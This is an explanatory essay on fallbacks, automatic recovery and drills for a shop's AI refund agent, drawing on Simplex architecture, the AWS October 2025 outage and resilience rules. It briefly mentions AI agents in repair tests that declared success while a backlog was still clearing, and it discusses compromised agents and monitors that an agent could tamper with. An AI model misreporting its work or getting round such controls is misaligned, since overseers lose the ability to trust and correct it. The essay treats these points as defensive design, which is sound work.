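Giving the employees an AI assistant could stop the backlog from growing by 5,000 claims a day, but it would turn the shop's manual mode into a second automatic mode. If the assistant recommends a decision on every claim and each employee confirms 300 a day, 20 people can handle all 6,000. But they would have 96 seconds per claim instead of nearly ten minutes, which is too little time to read the messages, check the order history and disagree. The software would therefore be making most of the decisions.

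Bainbridge similarly argued that if an operator only passes on a computer's instructions, the computer might as well activate the equipment directly, which would be more reliable. People who follow advice also react more slowly than those who work out what to do themselves, and they get no practice at thinking.

Manual mode doesn't have to mean pen and paper, though. Employees can use a great deal of software and still make the decisions:

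| Tool | Helps an employee decide | Makes the decision, or part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Asks for the order number, amount and reason | Fills in the reason from a model's reading of the claim |
| Calculator | Works out the refund when a gift card paid for half the order | Works out whether the customer should get one |
| Search | Lists all of the customer's orders | Shows only those that a model considers relevant |
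| Checklist | Reminds the employee to check the courier's data | Marks the check as passed |
| Queue sorting | Orders claims by date, amount or bank deadline | Orders claims by a model's estimate of whether they are genuine |

The useful test is whether an employee would have the evidence and time to notice a software error. An employee can easily catch a wrong total by checking it against the order, but would find it almost impossible to notice that an order is missing from a filtered list.

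Queue sorting can do more harm than it seems to, depending on how much of the queue people will reach. If they decide every claim by evening, the order changes waiting times by a few hours. But if they decide only 1,000 out of 6,000, the order also determines which 5,000 customers wait. An AI that ranks genuine-looking claims first would in practice refuse the others for weeks, before any employee has looked at them.

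Translation is harder to classify. If a customer writes in a language that nobody on duty reads, the employee still decides, but relies on a machine translation they can't check. The shop might accept this for small claims and wait for a human translator for large ones.

A recommending assistant may still be a sensible fallback when the agent's provider has an outage, if the assistant uses a different provider and has been tested on the shop's own claims. But the shop should judge it like any other standby model. A shop that counts it as the manual mode would have no other fallback if the assistant made the same mistakes as the agent.

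### Work that nobody can do by hand

Some systems handle too much work for people to take over a useful share of it. If the shop grows to 60,000 claims a day and still has 20 people on duty, those people will decide fewer than 2% of the claims. In other cases, the work must be done too quickly for people to do it. A bank that checks card payments for fraud while the customer waits at the till can't have staff do the checks, however many it employs.

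Bainbridge recommends shutting down a failing process automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. If the process can be left alone for several minutes, people can work out what is happening and shut it down themselves. Failures that need a response within seconds require reliable automation, however much it costs. If that isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says not to build the process.

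The shop can usually pause refunds. To do this safely, it keeps accepting claims, sends each customer a receipt, stores the photos and extends the return deadlines, but pays no refunds. The claim form must work without the agent, or the shop would lose the claims as well as the ability to decide them. A three-day pause would leave a backlog of 18,000 claims that would take six days to clear, only one day more than with the staff queue.

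The shop can also reduce the work by paying small claims without checking them. Suppose half of its claims, or 3,000 a day, are for less than £20, with an average of £12, and it normally refuses 10% of these. Paying them all would slow the backlog's growth from 5,000 claims a day to 2,000. The shop would wrongly pay 300 claims a day, at a cost of £3,600, but checking all 3,000 by hand would take 60 more employees, who would almost certainly cost more than that. False claims would probably increase once customers learned of the rule, so the shop should limit the number of unchecked refunds per customer and end the arrangement after a few days. Software would have to apply the rule, so this is also an automatic mode, but anyone can understand it, and the shop can estimate its cost beforehand.

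An aircraft in flight can't stop, and a hospital can postpone only some of its work. Before giving such work to an AI system, the operator has to decide how much of it people must be able to do by hand, and then keep enough people in practice. If a hospital needs staff to assess 40 urgent patients an hour during an outage and they can manage only 25, it has to train or hire more people, arrange for another hospital to take the other 15, or have a second automatic system ready.

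## When does automatic recovery help, and when does it make a failure worse?

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 hard above the Arizona desert. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to pull out of the dive. At about the time of the third call, the F-16's collision-avoidance software rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce software that overrides unsafe commands. Automatic recovery helped here because the student was unconscious and the instructor, who had understood the problem within seconds, could not control the student's aircraft.

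Few computing failures leave so little time, but many happen when nobody is watching, and a large operator may have hundreds of small ones a day. AWS's guidance on running AI agents, *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, warns that relying only on people for recovery can turn routine faults into incidents. But the speed of automatic recovery is dangerous if the software responds to a failure that isn't there, or responds wrongly to a real one.

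### A simple controller that takes over

The F-16's software is an example of the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described in a 2001 paper. A complex controller normally runs the system while a much simpler one stands by. A switch hands control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller couldn't recover. Engineers thoroughly verify the simple controller and the switch, but they don't need to verify the complex controller, which could be an AI model or, in the F-16, a human pilot.

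*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a programmer who has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program can rearrange the items in a list but can't add, remove or change any. When it finishes, a short check tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, however bad the fast program is, because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

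Boeing used a similar idea in the 777. It had decided against having separate teams write the same flight software, but gave the aircraft a second, simpler controller based on the older 747's control laws. The newer controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the limits that the simpler one can handle. According to Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha argues that a simple and reliable core matters more than how different the two programs are.

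A physical controller's commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because nobody may know the correct command. But the switch only has to check whether the simple controller could still recover afterwards. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. If a car brakes at a rate a, it can stop within a distance d only if its speed v satisfies

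v² ≤ 2ad

A car whose brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second can stop within 25 metres from speeds of up to 20 metres per second (72 km/h). If the switch checks ten times a second, the car travels two metres between checks at that top speed, so the simple controller has to take over 27 metres from the wall, or slightly earlier if the car could be accelerating. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this approach, shrinking the recoverable region by the furthest the system could move before the next check, as a common technique.

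The shop can apply the same reasoning to its refund agent. Suppose it can afford to lose £5,000 to an agent that starts paying every claim, and its payment company limits the agent's payouts to £400 a minute. If the monitor updates once a minute and the switch takes another two minutes, the agent could pay out another £1,200 after losses pass the threshold. The rule therefore has to trigger the switch at £3,800. Without the cap on payments, no threshold would be safe, because the agent could pay out £50,000 between two readings.

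This works only if the shop can measure what it wants to limit. It can measure payments per minute, but that number may look normal even when a returns policy has been misread. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose using Simplex to control vehicles and drones that rely on large AI models. The AI model may propose any action but is allowed to act only while the monitored conditions hold. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some conditions can't be monitored, such as those that depend on future events, and that a threshold based on tests isn't a guarantee.

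The switch also has to be trustworthy. Sha requires that faults in the complex controller can't corrupt the simple one or the software around it, that the simple one runs in time, and that the simple one works despite the faults the designers planned for. If the refund agent can edit the payment threshold, the first requirement fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so even a perfect switch wouldn't protect against a crash of the computer running both controllers.

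Finally, the system needs a safe state to go to. A car can stop, an aircraft can circle until it runs short of fuel, and the shop can pause refunds for a few days. Engineers usually prove in advance that the simple controller will reach such a state. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof, which would allow even the backup to be a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues explain that such a system keeps the last escape route that passed the check and follows it if the backup fails to find a new one. This depends on predicting where the route leads, which is much easier for an aircraft than for a database that several programs are changing at once.

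### AWS's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025

An outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region in October 2025 involved several kinds of recovery software, none of which AWS describes as AI. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what happened. All times below are Pacific.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs look up its network address through DNS. Services of this kind have hundreds of thousands of DNS records, far too many for people to maintain by hand, so AWS automated the work. One program, the Planner, regularly produced a new plan of which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, ran independently at separate sites and put the plans into effect. If one or two copies stopped, another could continue. But all three changed the same records, and shortly before midnight on 19 October they interfered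 with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, then ran into unusual delays while applying it.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans in the meantime, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up process to delete plans much older than the one it had just applied.
4. The first Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, overwrote the newer plan for DynamoDB's main address with its old one.
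5. The clean-up process deleted that old plan, which was now the active one.

DynamoDB's main address then had no DNS records. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped all three Enactors from applying another plan, so the extra copies didn't help. From 11:48 p.m., programs couldn't make new connections to DynamoDB through that address. Engineers identified the cause at 12:38 a.m. By 1:15 they had restored some internal connections and repaired tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. They had corrected all the DNS records by hand by 2:25, and customers could connect again by 2:40, as the old DNS answers stored on their machines expired.

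DynamoDB was working again, but another AWS service, EC2, was not. EC2 rents out virtual machines, and its management software has to check in with each physical server every few minutes to keep a lease on it. The checks needed DynamoDB, so the leases had been expiring since midnight. Virtual machines already running were unaffected, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on servers without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that the requests timed out, and the retries added to the backlog.

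AWS had no established procedure for this collapse, so engineers tried several remedies carefully, for fear of making it worse. At 4:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. All the servers had leases again by 5:28, but the software that connects new virtual machines to the network had built up a backlog that took until 10:36 to clear. Engineers started lifting the limits on requests at 11:23, and EC2 was fully back at 1:50 p.m.

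The network delay caused another failure. AWS's load balancers, which share traffic among machines, use health checks to find broken machines and stop sending them traffic. Some new machines failed these checks only because their network settings hadn't arrived. Their results alternated between failing and passing, so AWS repeatedly removed them and put them back. The extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic failover away from entire sites and took working capacity out of service. Monitoring detected the trouble at 6:52 a.m., and at 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back and stopped the connection errors. They turned it on again at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered.

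Recovery software prolonged the outage in other services too. Redshift, a data-analysis service, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. It started replacing them while EC2 couldn't supply new ones, so customers' databases got stuck partway through the change. The last of these databases became available again at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, nearly 14 hours after the main outage ended. The website where customers ask AWS for help switched to another region as planned, but a program that looks up customers' accounts was returning invalid responses, which locked legitimate users out. The designers had set the website to bypass that program if it failed to respond, but not if its responses were invalid.

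The outage doesn't show that AWS would have done better without automation. Roman Siewko, a consultant quoted in InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System*, put AWS's availability at 99.84% over the year to 25 October 2025 and 99.95% over five years. That is about 14 hours of downtime in the year and 22 hours in five years. He put this outage at about 15 hours, which would account for most of the downtime in both periods. Nobody has counted the smaller failures that automation repaired in that time, so outage reports alone probably make automatic recovery look worse than it is.

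### How recovery software goes wrong

A failed health check can mean that a machine is broken, but also that the checker is slow or that something the machine relies on has failed. AWS's *Failure management* advises that a health check should cover only the dependencies a service really needs, because including a minor one can spread its failure. Cloudsoft's *Consequences of bad health checks in AWS Application Load Balancer* describes an overloaded database that answered health checks too slowly. The load balancer treated the application's servers as faulty and removed them, which took the application offline for a few minutes. With no users, the database recovered, the servers passed their checks, and the cycle began again. Nobody received an alert because the company had set its alarm for outages of 15 minutes and each cycle was shorter.

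The delayed Enactor checked that its plan was newer, but the check was out of date by the time it wrote the plan. A recovery agent at the shop could make the same mistake. Suppose it finds the claims database damaged at 3:00 in the morning and asks to restore the midnight copy. By the time a manager approves at 3:40, an engineer has repaired the database and employees have entered 80 decisions, which the restoration would erase. The database should reject the restoration if anything has changed since the agent's check. Checking again just before writing helps less, since another program could still make a change between the check and the write.

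The clean-up process destroyed the last good state because it deleted old plans without checking whether they were in use. A safer process would keep the active plan and the last one known to work, regardless of age. The shop's own clean-up needs similar protection. If the agent has been corrupting records for 31 days and the shop deletes copies after 30, every remaining copy is bad, even though the nightly job has reported success every time.

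A recovery surge can keep a repaired system from recovering, as it did with the EC2 leases. AWS gives no figures, but in an invented example, 10,000 servers request a lease at once, the management software handles 1,000 requests a minute in order, and each request expires after four minutes. The first 4,000 succeed. The other 6,000 servers then send new requests, which join the queue behind their expired ones. If the software can't recognise expired requests, it spends the next six minutes on them, by which time the new requests have expired too, so it works at full speed without granting any more leases. Emptying the queue and admitting 3,000 requests at a time would finish the job in about ten minutes. An AI agent could easily miss this kind of failure, since some agents in repair tests declared success while a backlog was still clearing.

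A fallback can also cause a surge. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes an outage of Amazon's shopping site around 2001. The site kept shipping times in a cache, a temporary store on each web server, because the main database couldn't handle every request. If a cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. The database locked up and the entire site went down. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they stopped worldwide too. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping times.

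The article concludes that Amazon should almost never use this kind of fallback, and should instead make the primary more reliable or keep the alternative in constant use. AWS is more favourable to fallback for AI agents, and recommends a chain of alternatives for each of an agent's abilities, including a second model if the first is unavailable. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the second model can handle the load, but the shop can't assume it will. When a large model provider fails, thousands of its customers may switch to the same competitor within minutes. The shop should find out how many claims an hour the second provider has promised to accept during such an outage.

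### How reliable is the switch?

Suppose the primary fails in a given week with probability p. The switch then works with probability c, which includes noticing the failure. The standby fails with probability q when it is called on. The shop loses both systems if the primary fails and the switch doesn't work, or if the switch works but the standby fails:

p(1 − c) + pcq = p(1 − c + cq)

With p = 0.01, c = 0.95 and q = 0.05, the risk is 0.000975, or about one in 1,000. With a perfect switch, it would be 0.0005, so a switch that works 95% of the time nearly doubles the risk.

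| Chance that the switch works | Chance that the standby fails | Chance of losing both |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 99% | 5% | 0.06% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.10% |
| 95% | 1% | 0.06% |
| 95% | 0% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 5% | 0.72% |

Raising the switch's success rate from 95% to 99% reduces the risk as much as cutting the standby's failure rate from 5% to 1%. If the switch works only 95% of the time, even a perfect standby can't bring the risk below 0.05%. Operators may still spend months comparing standbys and only an afternoon writing the script that switches to the one they choose. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) identifies the rule for switching as the main difficulty in designing a Simplex system.

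The last row could describe an agent that makes wrong decisions without stopping. If the monitor detects this only 30% of the time, a standby that works 95% of the time prevents fewer than three in ten failures. The q in the formula must also be the value that applies when the primary is down. Shared dependencies can make that value far higher than the one from an ordinary test.

A switch that works well can hide a primary that is getting worse. Suppose the shop's software passes a claim to the second model whenever the agent doesn't answer, with the same probabilities for each claim. If the agent fails on 1% of the 6,000 daily claims, 60 need the second model and about six get no decision. If the agent's failures rise to 20%, 1,200 need the second model and 117 get no decision. A dashboard of completed claims would show a fall only from 99.9% to 98%, which employees might attribute to a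 bad week. But if the second model then has an outage, 1,200 customers a day get no decision, compared with 60 if the agent were still failing on 1% of claims.

The shop can avoid this by setting an alarm on the number of claims that go to the second model, even when all of them succeed. AWS's *REL11-BP02 Fail over to healthy resources* lists automatic repair without notification as a common mistake. AWS's guidance on agents adds that users should know when a fallback is giving them a lower-quality answer.

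### Real failures and false triggers

The formula leaves out what happens when the switch acts although the primary is fine. Suppose that four times a year the refund agent starts paying every claim, and responding immediately instead of after 40 minutes saves £2,500 each time. Suppose the rule also triggers falsely 20 times a year, perhaps because of product recalls or busy Mondays. That would be quite a good rule, because a monitor that checks every minute makes 525,600 checks a year, and only about one in 26,000 would be a false trigger.

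The cost of these false triggers depends on what the rule does. If it switches to the rules-only mode for an hour, 150 claims wait. At 50p for each delay and £25 for a manager's time, that costs £100. If the rule also overwrites the claims database with the midnight copy, it erases an average of half a day's work, or 3,000 decisions. Recreating them at £2 each costs £6,000.

| | Switch to rules-only mode | Load the midnight copy |
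|---|---|---|
| Saved in four real failures | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Cost of 20 false triggers | £2,000 | £120,000 |
| Result for the year | £8,000 gain | £110,000 loss |
| False triggers that cancel the saving from one real failure | 25 | 0.4 |

The table understates the harm of the destructive rule because it leaves out the good decisions the rule would erase in a real failure. Even so, the rule does more good than harm only if at least 71% of its triggers are real failures, compared with 4% for the reversible rule. A better monitor may not reach 71%, because real failures are so rare.

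Requiring a person's approval does not help much. If approval takes 15 minutes, the shop saves only about £1,560 per real failure, or £6,250 a year, and it loses £6,000 of that if the approver wrongly agrees to one of the 20 false alarms. The shop does much better if the rule switches to the rules-only mode immediately and people decide about the database in the morning, when they have seen what is wrong with it.

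The designers of the F-16's system had a similar concern. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. A system that pulls up during a landing or mid-air refuelling could itself cause a crash. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, leaving them without its protection.

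To find out when the software should act, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers had the system wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a recovery. An alert pilot would have acted by then, so the system would rarely interrupt one. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a lift door needs the opposite balance. Failing to detect a person in the doorway is serious, while reopening unnecessarily delays the lift by a few seconds.

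### Limits on automatic action

A rate limit restricts how much the software can change at once. After the October outage, AWS said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Suppose the shop's website runs on ten servers and needs six. If the software can remove only three, a faulty health check that fails all ten still leaves seven working, and customers notice nothing. If eight are really broken, the limit keeps five of them in service and many requests fail, but the two good servers couldn't have carried the load anyway. For the same reason, some systems "fail open", which means they keep sending traffic to every machine when all of them appear unhealthy. Twilio's *How to use Health Checks to improve AWS Load Balancer Resiliency* describes address records that work this way.

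Rate limits also help with recovery surges. AWS planned to restrict incoming work according to the length of the queue, as its engineers had done by hand. An AI recovery agent also needs a limit on its attempts. The shop might allow it three restarts an hour and then require it to call someone, since a fourth restart is unlikely to help if the first three failed.

A one-way stop lets software turn something off but not on again. Hobbs and colleagues call such a design "latched", meaning that the backup stays in control until a separate condition is met, which may be a person's decision. The shop already lets any duty manager stop the agent's payments and requires two people to restart them. It could give its automatic rule the same power to stop them, so that a compromised agent couldn't regain access just because payments looked normal for a minute. But if each false trigger then kept the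 shop in the rules-only mode for six hours while it waited for two people, it would cost about £475 instead of £100. Twenty of them would cost £9,500, nearly all of the £10,000 that the rule saves, so the shop would need either fewer false triggers or people it can reach at night.

A holding period makes the software wait before it acts or before it switches back. In its guidance on agents, AWS gives the example of cutting off a failing service when half of its requests fail within 60 seconds, then testing every 30 seconds whether it has recovered. AWS also warns against switching back too soon. The shop could send the agent 5% of claims for an hour before sending it the rest, which would also avoid a surge of claims.

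Waiting before acting in a real failure costs the shop about £63 a minute, based on £2,500 for 40 minutes. Requiring three bad readings in a row instead of one adds two minutes, or about £500 a year over four real failures. If the extra readings prevent half of the false triggers, they save £1,000 with the reversible rule. They may prevent fewer, because a faulty sensor is often wrong three times in a row.

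The software should also stop relying on measurements that may be wrong or out of date. The F-16's system doesn't start a recovery if a part it depends on has failed, because a false reading of which way is up could make it roll the aircraft over and pull it into the ground. If the shop's payment total hasn't changed for 20 minutes, the monitor may have lost its connection. It's still reasonable for the software to switch to the rules-only mode, which the shop can easily reverse, but not to load an old copy of the database.

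Irreversible steps, such as deleting or overwriting data, need a person's approval as well as a fresh check when they run. The approval request should specify what would be lost, because an approver would probably question "erase 750 decisions made since midnight" but not "restore database".

People also need a way to turn the recovery software off. AWS engineers ended the load-balancer errors by disabling the failover, and F-16 pilots trusted their system more because they could switch it off. At the shop, the off switch has to work without the recovery agent's approval and without the systems the agent is repairing. The runbook should list the protections that stop when the agent is off, so that someone can do that work by hand until it is back on.

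## What evidence shows that a fallback will work?

According to the shop's runbook, a duty manager can send new claims to the rules-only mode within ten minutes. Nobody knows whether that is true until someone tests it, and some tests reveal much more than others.

### Five kinds of test

The easiest test is to read through the runbook. In a tabletop exercise, someone describes an emergency to staff in a meeting room, and each person explains what they would do. AWS recommends doing this every quarter to catch outdated references and missing steps. The shop might discover that its runbook still lists a finance manager who left in March, but it won't notice that the envelope in the safe contains last year's password, because nobody opens the envelope during the exercise.

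Restoring a data backup tests the copy itself. The shop loads last night's copy into an empty database, times the process and compares some payments with the payment company's statement. Swanson and colleagues advise testing backups at the alternate site too, in case the equipment there doesn't support them. A successful restoration shows that the shop can recover its records, but not that the decisions in them were right.

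Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see how the system responds. The shop could give the agent a misleading returns policy for 50 test claims and see whether anyone notices the wrong decisions. But people can inject only the faults they think of. Facebook used to run regular "storm" exercises in which it took services, data centres and whole regions offline. On 4 October 2021, a faulty command disconnected the global backbone network linking its data centres, and its services were down until the evening. Facebook (2021) credits the exercises with helping engineers bring services back without another general failure, but no exercise had simulated losing the backbone.

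Switching the primary off tests the failover, the standby and the staff together. AWS warns that operators often test recovery one component at a time, so they don't discover failures that spread across several components until a real incident. It recommends full drills twice a year in a non-production environment, a copy of the system that customers don't use. Swanson and colleagues would run drills on the real systems where feasible. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an account of Google's annual disaster drills in Communications of the ACM, reports that copies may be configured quite differently from the real systems, but that drills on the real systems have caused accidental outages and cost Google revenue.

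But if the shop blocks its agent on a quiet day, the login service, the network and every colleague are still available. In a harder drill, testers also make some of these unavailable. In one Google drill, testers simulated an earthquake by shutting down a data centre near headquarters. Some teams moved their services to their own workstations, but the testers had disconnected the headquarters campus too. The shutdown also broke the login systems in unexpected ways and locked most teams out of their workstations.

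In that drill, an approvals system switched over correctly but was useless because all the critical approvers, and the only people who could change the list of approvers, were at headquarters. In another test, a data centre needed diesel for its generators, and the staff didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure. One employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card. Testing one system at a time would probably have missed most of these problems.

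### How little a clean record proves

Suppose the fallback fails on demand with probability q, and each drill is an independent trial under the same conditions as a real emergency. The chance that n drills all succeed is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A fallback that fails 22% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing 12 drills in a row.

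| Drills, all successful | Upper bound on failure on demand | Years needed at two drills a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 1 |
| 6 | 39% | 3 |
| 12 | 22% | 6 |
| 29 | 10% | 14.5 |
| 59 | 5% | 29.5 |
| 299 | 1% | 149.5 |

The shop could accept less confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a commentary on medical trials in which nobody has a bad reaction, recommends a formula that works for any confidence level. For 80% confidence, 0.2 replaces 0.05 in the formula, and the shop needs 32 drills without a failure to show a failure rate below 5%, which still takes 16 years. If it keeps 95% confidence and one drill fails, it needs 93 drills in total. Strictly speaking, it should restart the count whenever it repairs the fallback, because the earlier drills tested a different version. Over 30 years, it will also replace the model, the policy and most of the staff many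 times, which changes what the drills test.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between test failures can make reliability claims dangerously optimistic. The shop's drills could easily be correlated, since the same experienced manager may run all of them on weekday mornings.

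### Adding an argument from design

More drills on ordinary days can't tell the shop what happens when the primary and the fallback lose something they share. The chance that the fallback fails once the primary has failed is

q = s + (1 − s)u

where s is the share of the primary's failures whose cause also disables the fallback, and u is the chance that the fallback fails for an unrelated reason in the remaining cases. Ordinary drills provide evidence only about u. To estimate s, the shop has to trace dependencies and look at its past outages.

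In 28 of the 88 hours when the shop's agent was down last year, or about 32%, the cause would also have disabled the rules-only mode. After 12 clean drills, the chance that the mode fails for some other reason could still be as high as 22%, so the overall chance that it fails when needed could be as high as 47%. Another 47 clean drills would take more than 23 years and lower that upper limit to 35%. Moving the rules-only mode to another provider with its own login would nearly eliminate the shared causes and lower the limit to about 22% without more drills.

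Drills can help with s too if they withhold services the fallback might depend on. If the rules-only mode can't start without the agent's DNS servers, it will fail every time those servers are blocked. A drill will reveal this only if it blocks the servers, and one such drill is enough. The shop will therefore probably learn more by withholding something different each time than by repeating the same drill. A pass is good evidence that the fallback can work without whatever was withheld, but the shop has to check again when the software changes.

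Reasoning from a fallback's design can also be wrong. The Google teams that moved to their workstations presumably thought these would survive the loss of a data centre. The shop should list its reasons for believing the fallback is independent and use the drills to test the ones it is least sure of.

### A drill for the refund system

CMS's *Information System Contingency Plan (ISCP) Exercise Handbook*, written for the US agency that runs the Medicare health programme, offers a useful template. Every exercise has a facilitator who runs it, observers who record what happens, objectives with measurable outcomes, and "injects", which are new problems that the facilitator introduces along the way. For the refund shop, the plan might look like this:

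| Part | Plan |
|---|---|
| Time | A weekday from 10:00 to 14:00. Employees know the month but not the day. |
| Trigger | The facilitator turns off the automatic switch and sends the payment monitor false readings above £10,000 an hour for ten minutes. |
| Withheld | The refund agent, the usual login service, the office network, the online runbook, all AI assistants, and the engineer who maintains the agent. |
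| Inject at 11:00 | The backup administrator stops answering calls. Two employees must find 20 wrong refunds that the facilitator paid to test cards the day before. |
| Measurements | Minutes from the alert until the agent's payments stop and until both test claims give the right result; claims decided by 14:00; errors in a sample of 100 decisions; wrong refunds found; customers paid twice. |
| Pass mark | Payments stop within five minutes. Both test claims are right within ten. Staff and rules decide at least 800 of the 1,000 claims that arrive, with at most three errors in the sample. The two employees find at least 18 of the 20 refunds. No customer gets two payments. |
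| Stop early | A real emergency begins, or more than 400 claims are waiting. The facilitator then reconnects everything. |
| Return to normal | Staff finish the claims they have opened and check their records against the payment company's statement. The finance manager and a duty manager agree to restart the agent, which gets 5% of new claims for an hour while staff check its decisions, then the rest. |

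The 800-claim mark is based on how many claims the employees and the rules can decide in four hours. At 50 claims each per eight-hour day, the 18 employees who aren't searching the log can decide about 450, and the rules can decide about 400. The total of about 850 leaves some time for the switch. If the shop set the mark after seeing the result, it would be tempted to call 600 a success.

The drill continues after the agent restarts because nearly 200 claims are still waiting, and the CMS handbook lists the time to clear a backlog among the things an exercise should measure. With spare capacity of 125 claims an hour, the agent would clear the backlog shortly before five o'clock.

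Under the same handbook, it is a finding if participants arrive without their own copy of the plan. Swanson and colleagues also recommend training staff to do their part without the document, since it may be unavailable for the first few hours. The shop could test both by asking the duty manager to begin from memory and then fetch the printed copy.

A drill has failed if the facilitator tells employees where the envelope is, even if the rest goes well. Google lets teams exempt a service from a test they know it can't pass, but it still counts the service as having failed. The shop should do the same if it already knows, for example, that employees can't open customers' photos without the agent's software. Someone then has to fix the problem. CMS requires a written plan for any weakness that a team can't correct promptly.

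### When software runs and grades the drill

Two drills a year is so few that the shop may want software to run more. AWS says the most advanced operators continuously assess their emergency readiness through "instrumented drills". Suppose a program switches a test copy of the refund system to the rules-only mode every night, submits some claims and grades the outcome. After a year of clean results, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.8%.

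That figure applies only to the conditions in which the program can run. Suppose it signs in through the same login service as the agent and the rules-only mode. If that service is down one night, the program can't start and records no result. The dashboard shows 364 passes and no failures, although the missing night was the only one that resembled a real emergency. The shop should count a missing result as a failure until someone explains it.

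Grading can hide a shared fault too. Suppose a drill tests the second model on 1,000 claims, 20 of which involve the clause that the agent misreads. The second model gets 18 of the 20 wrong. If the grader is an AI model with a similar misunderstanding, it might accept 16 of those wrong answers and report only two errors, a rate of 0.2%. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, which makes this outcome more likely. Ordinary software can make the same mistake. If it takes its correct answers from the warehouse's record of returned parcels, it will approve every refund that a faulty scanner caused.

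Facebook's outage shows that an automatic check can also be faulty. The company had an audit tool meant to stop dangerous commands, but Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* reports that a bug kept the tool from stopping the command that disconnected the backbone.

To test the grader, an employee might secretly change a rule in the test copy of the fallback once a month so that it pays a £500 claim, and see whether the program reports a failure. Two employees could work out the right answers beforehand from the courier's data and the written policy, and software can compare the results with those answers. Someone who doesn't maintain the agent or the drill program should be able to read the raw output.

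### What the rules require, and from when

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires that people can oversee such a system, override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Article 15 requires it to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but the article doesn't require them to have a backup.

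These duties don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that already have their own EU safety rules. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of the Annex III uses, which were due to be covered from August 2026. A refund agent probably doesn't count as high-risk, so the shop may never have to comply. High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

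Even for a high-risk system, the three articles leave much about independence open. Article 12 doesn't require the log to be kept where the AI system can't alter it. Article 14 ensures that someone can stop the system, but doesn't specify who does the work afterwards. A developer that relies on redundancy under Article 15 could use a second copy of the same model.

Under the contingency planning guide by Swanson and colleagues, in force for US federal agencies since 2010, the required test depends on how much harm an outage would do. A tabletop exercise is enough for low-impact systems, while moderate-impact systems need an exercise that includes recovery from a data backup. For high-impact systems, staff must switch to the alternate location and then fully restore the original system. The guide lets each agency decide how often to test. CMS requires an exercise every year and a technical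 test at least every other year.

The guide advises placing the alternate site where the same hazard is unlikely to reach it, and warns that a commercial site may not have room for all its customers if a disaster affects many of them at once. But the guide's most expensive option, a mirrored site, is identical to the primary "in all technical respects". It protects against a fire, but if the primary misread a policy, the mirrored site would misread it the same way. NIST (2026) has since published a draft guide to recovering industrial control systems and took comments on it until 8 July.

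The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) comes closest to requiring independence. It covers banks, insurers and payment companies, and has applied since 17 January 2025, according to the storage vendor FAST LTA (2026). Article 12 requires these firms to test their backup and restoration procedures periodically (European Union, 2022). When they restore data using their own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the "source" system. These rules apply to the shop's payment company but not to the shop.

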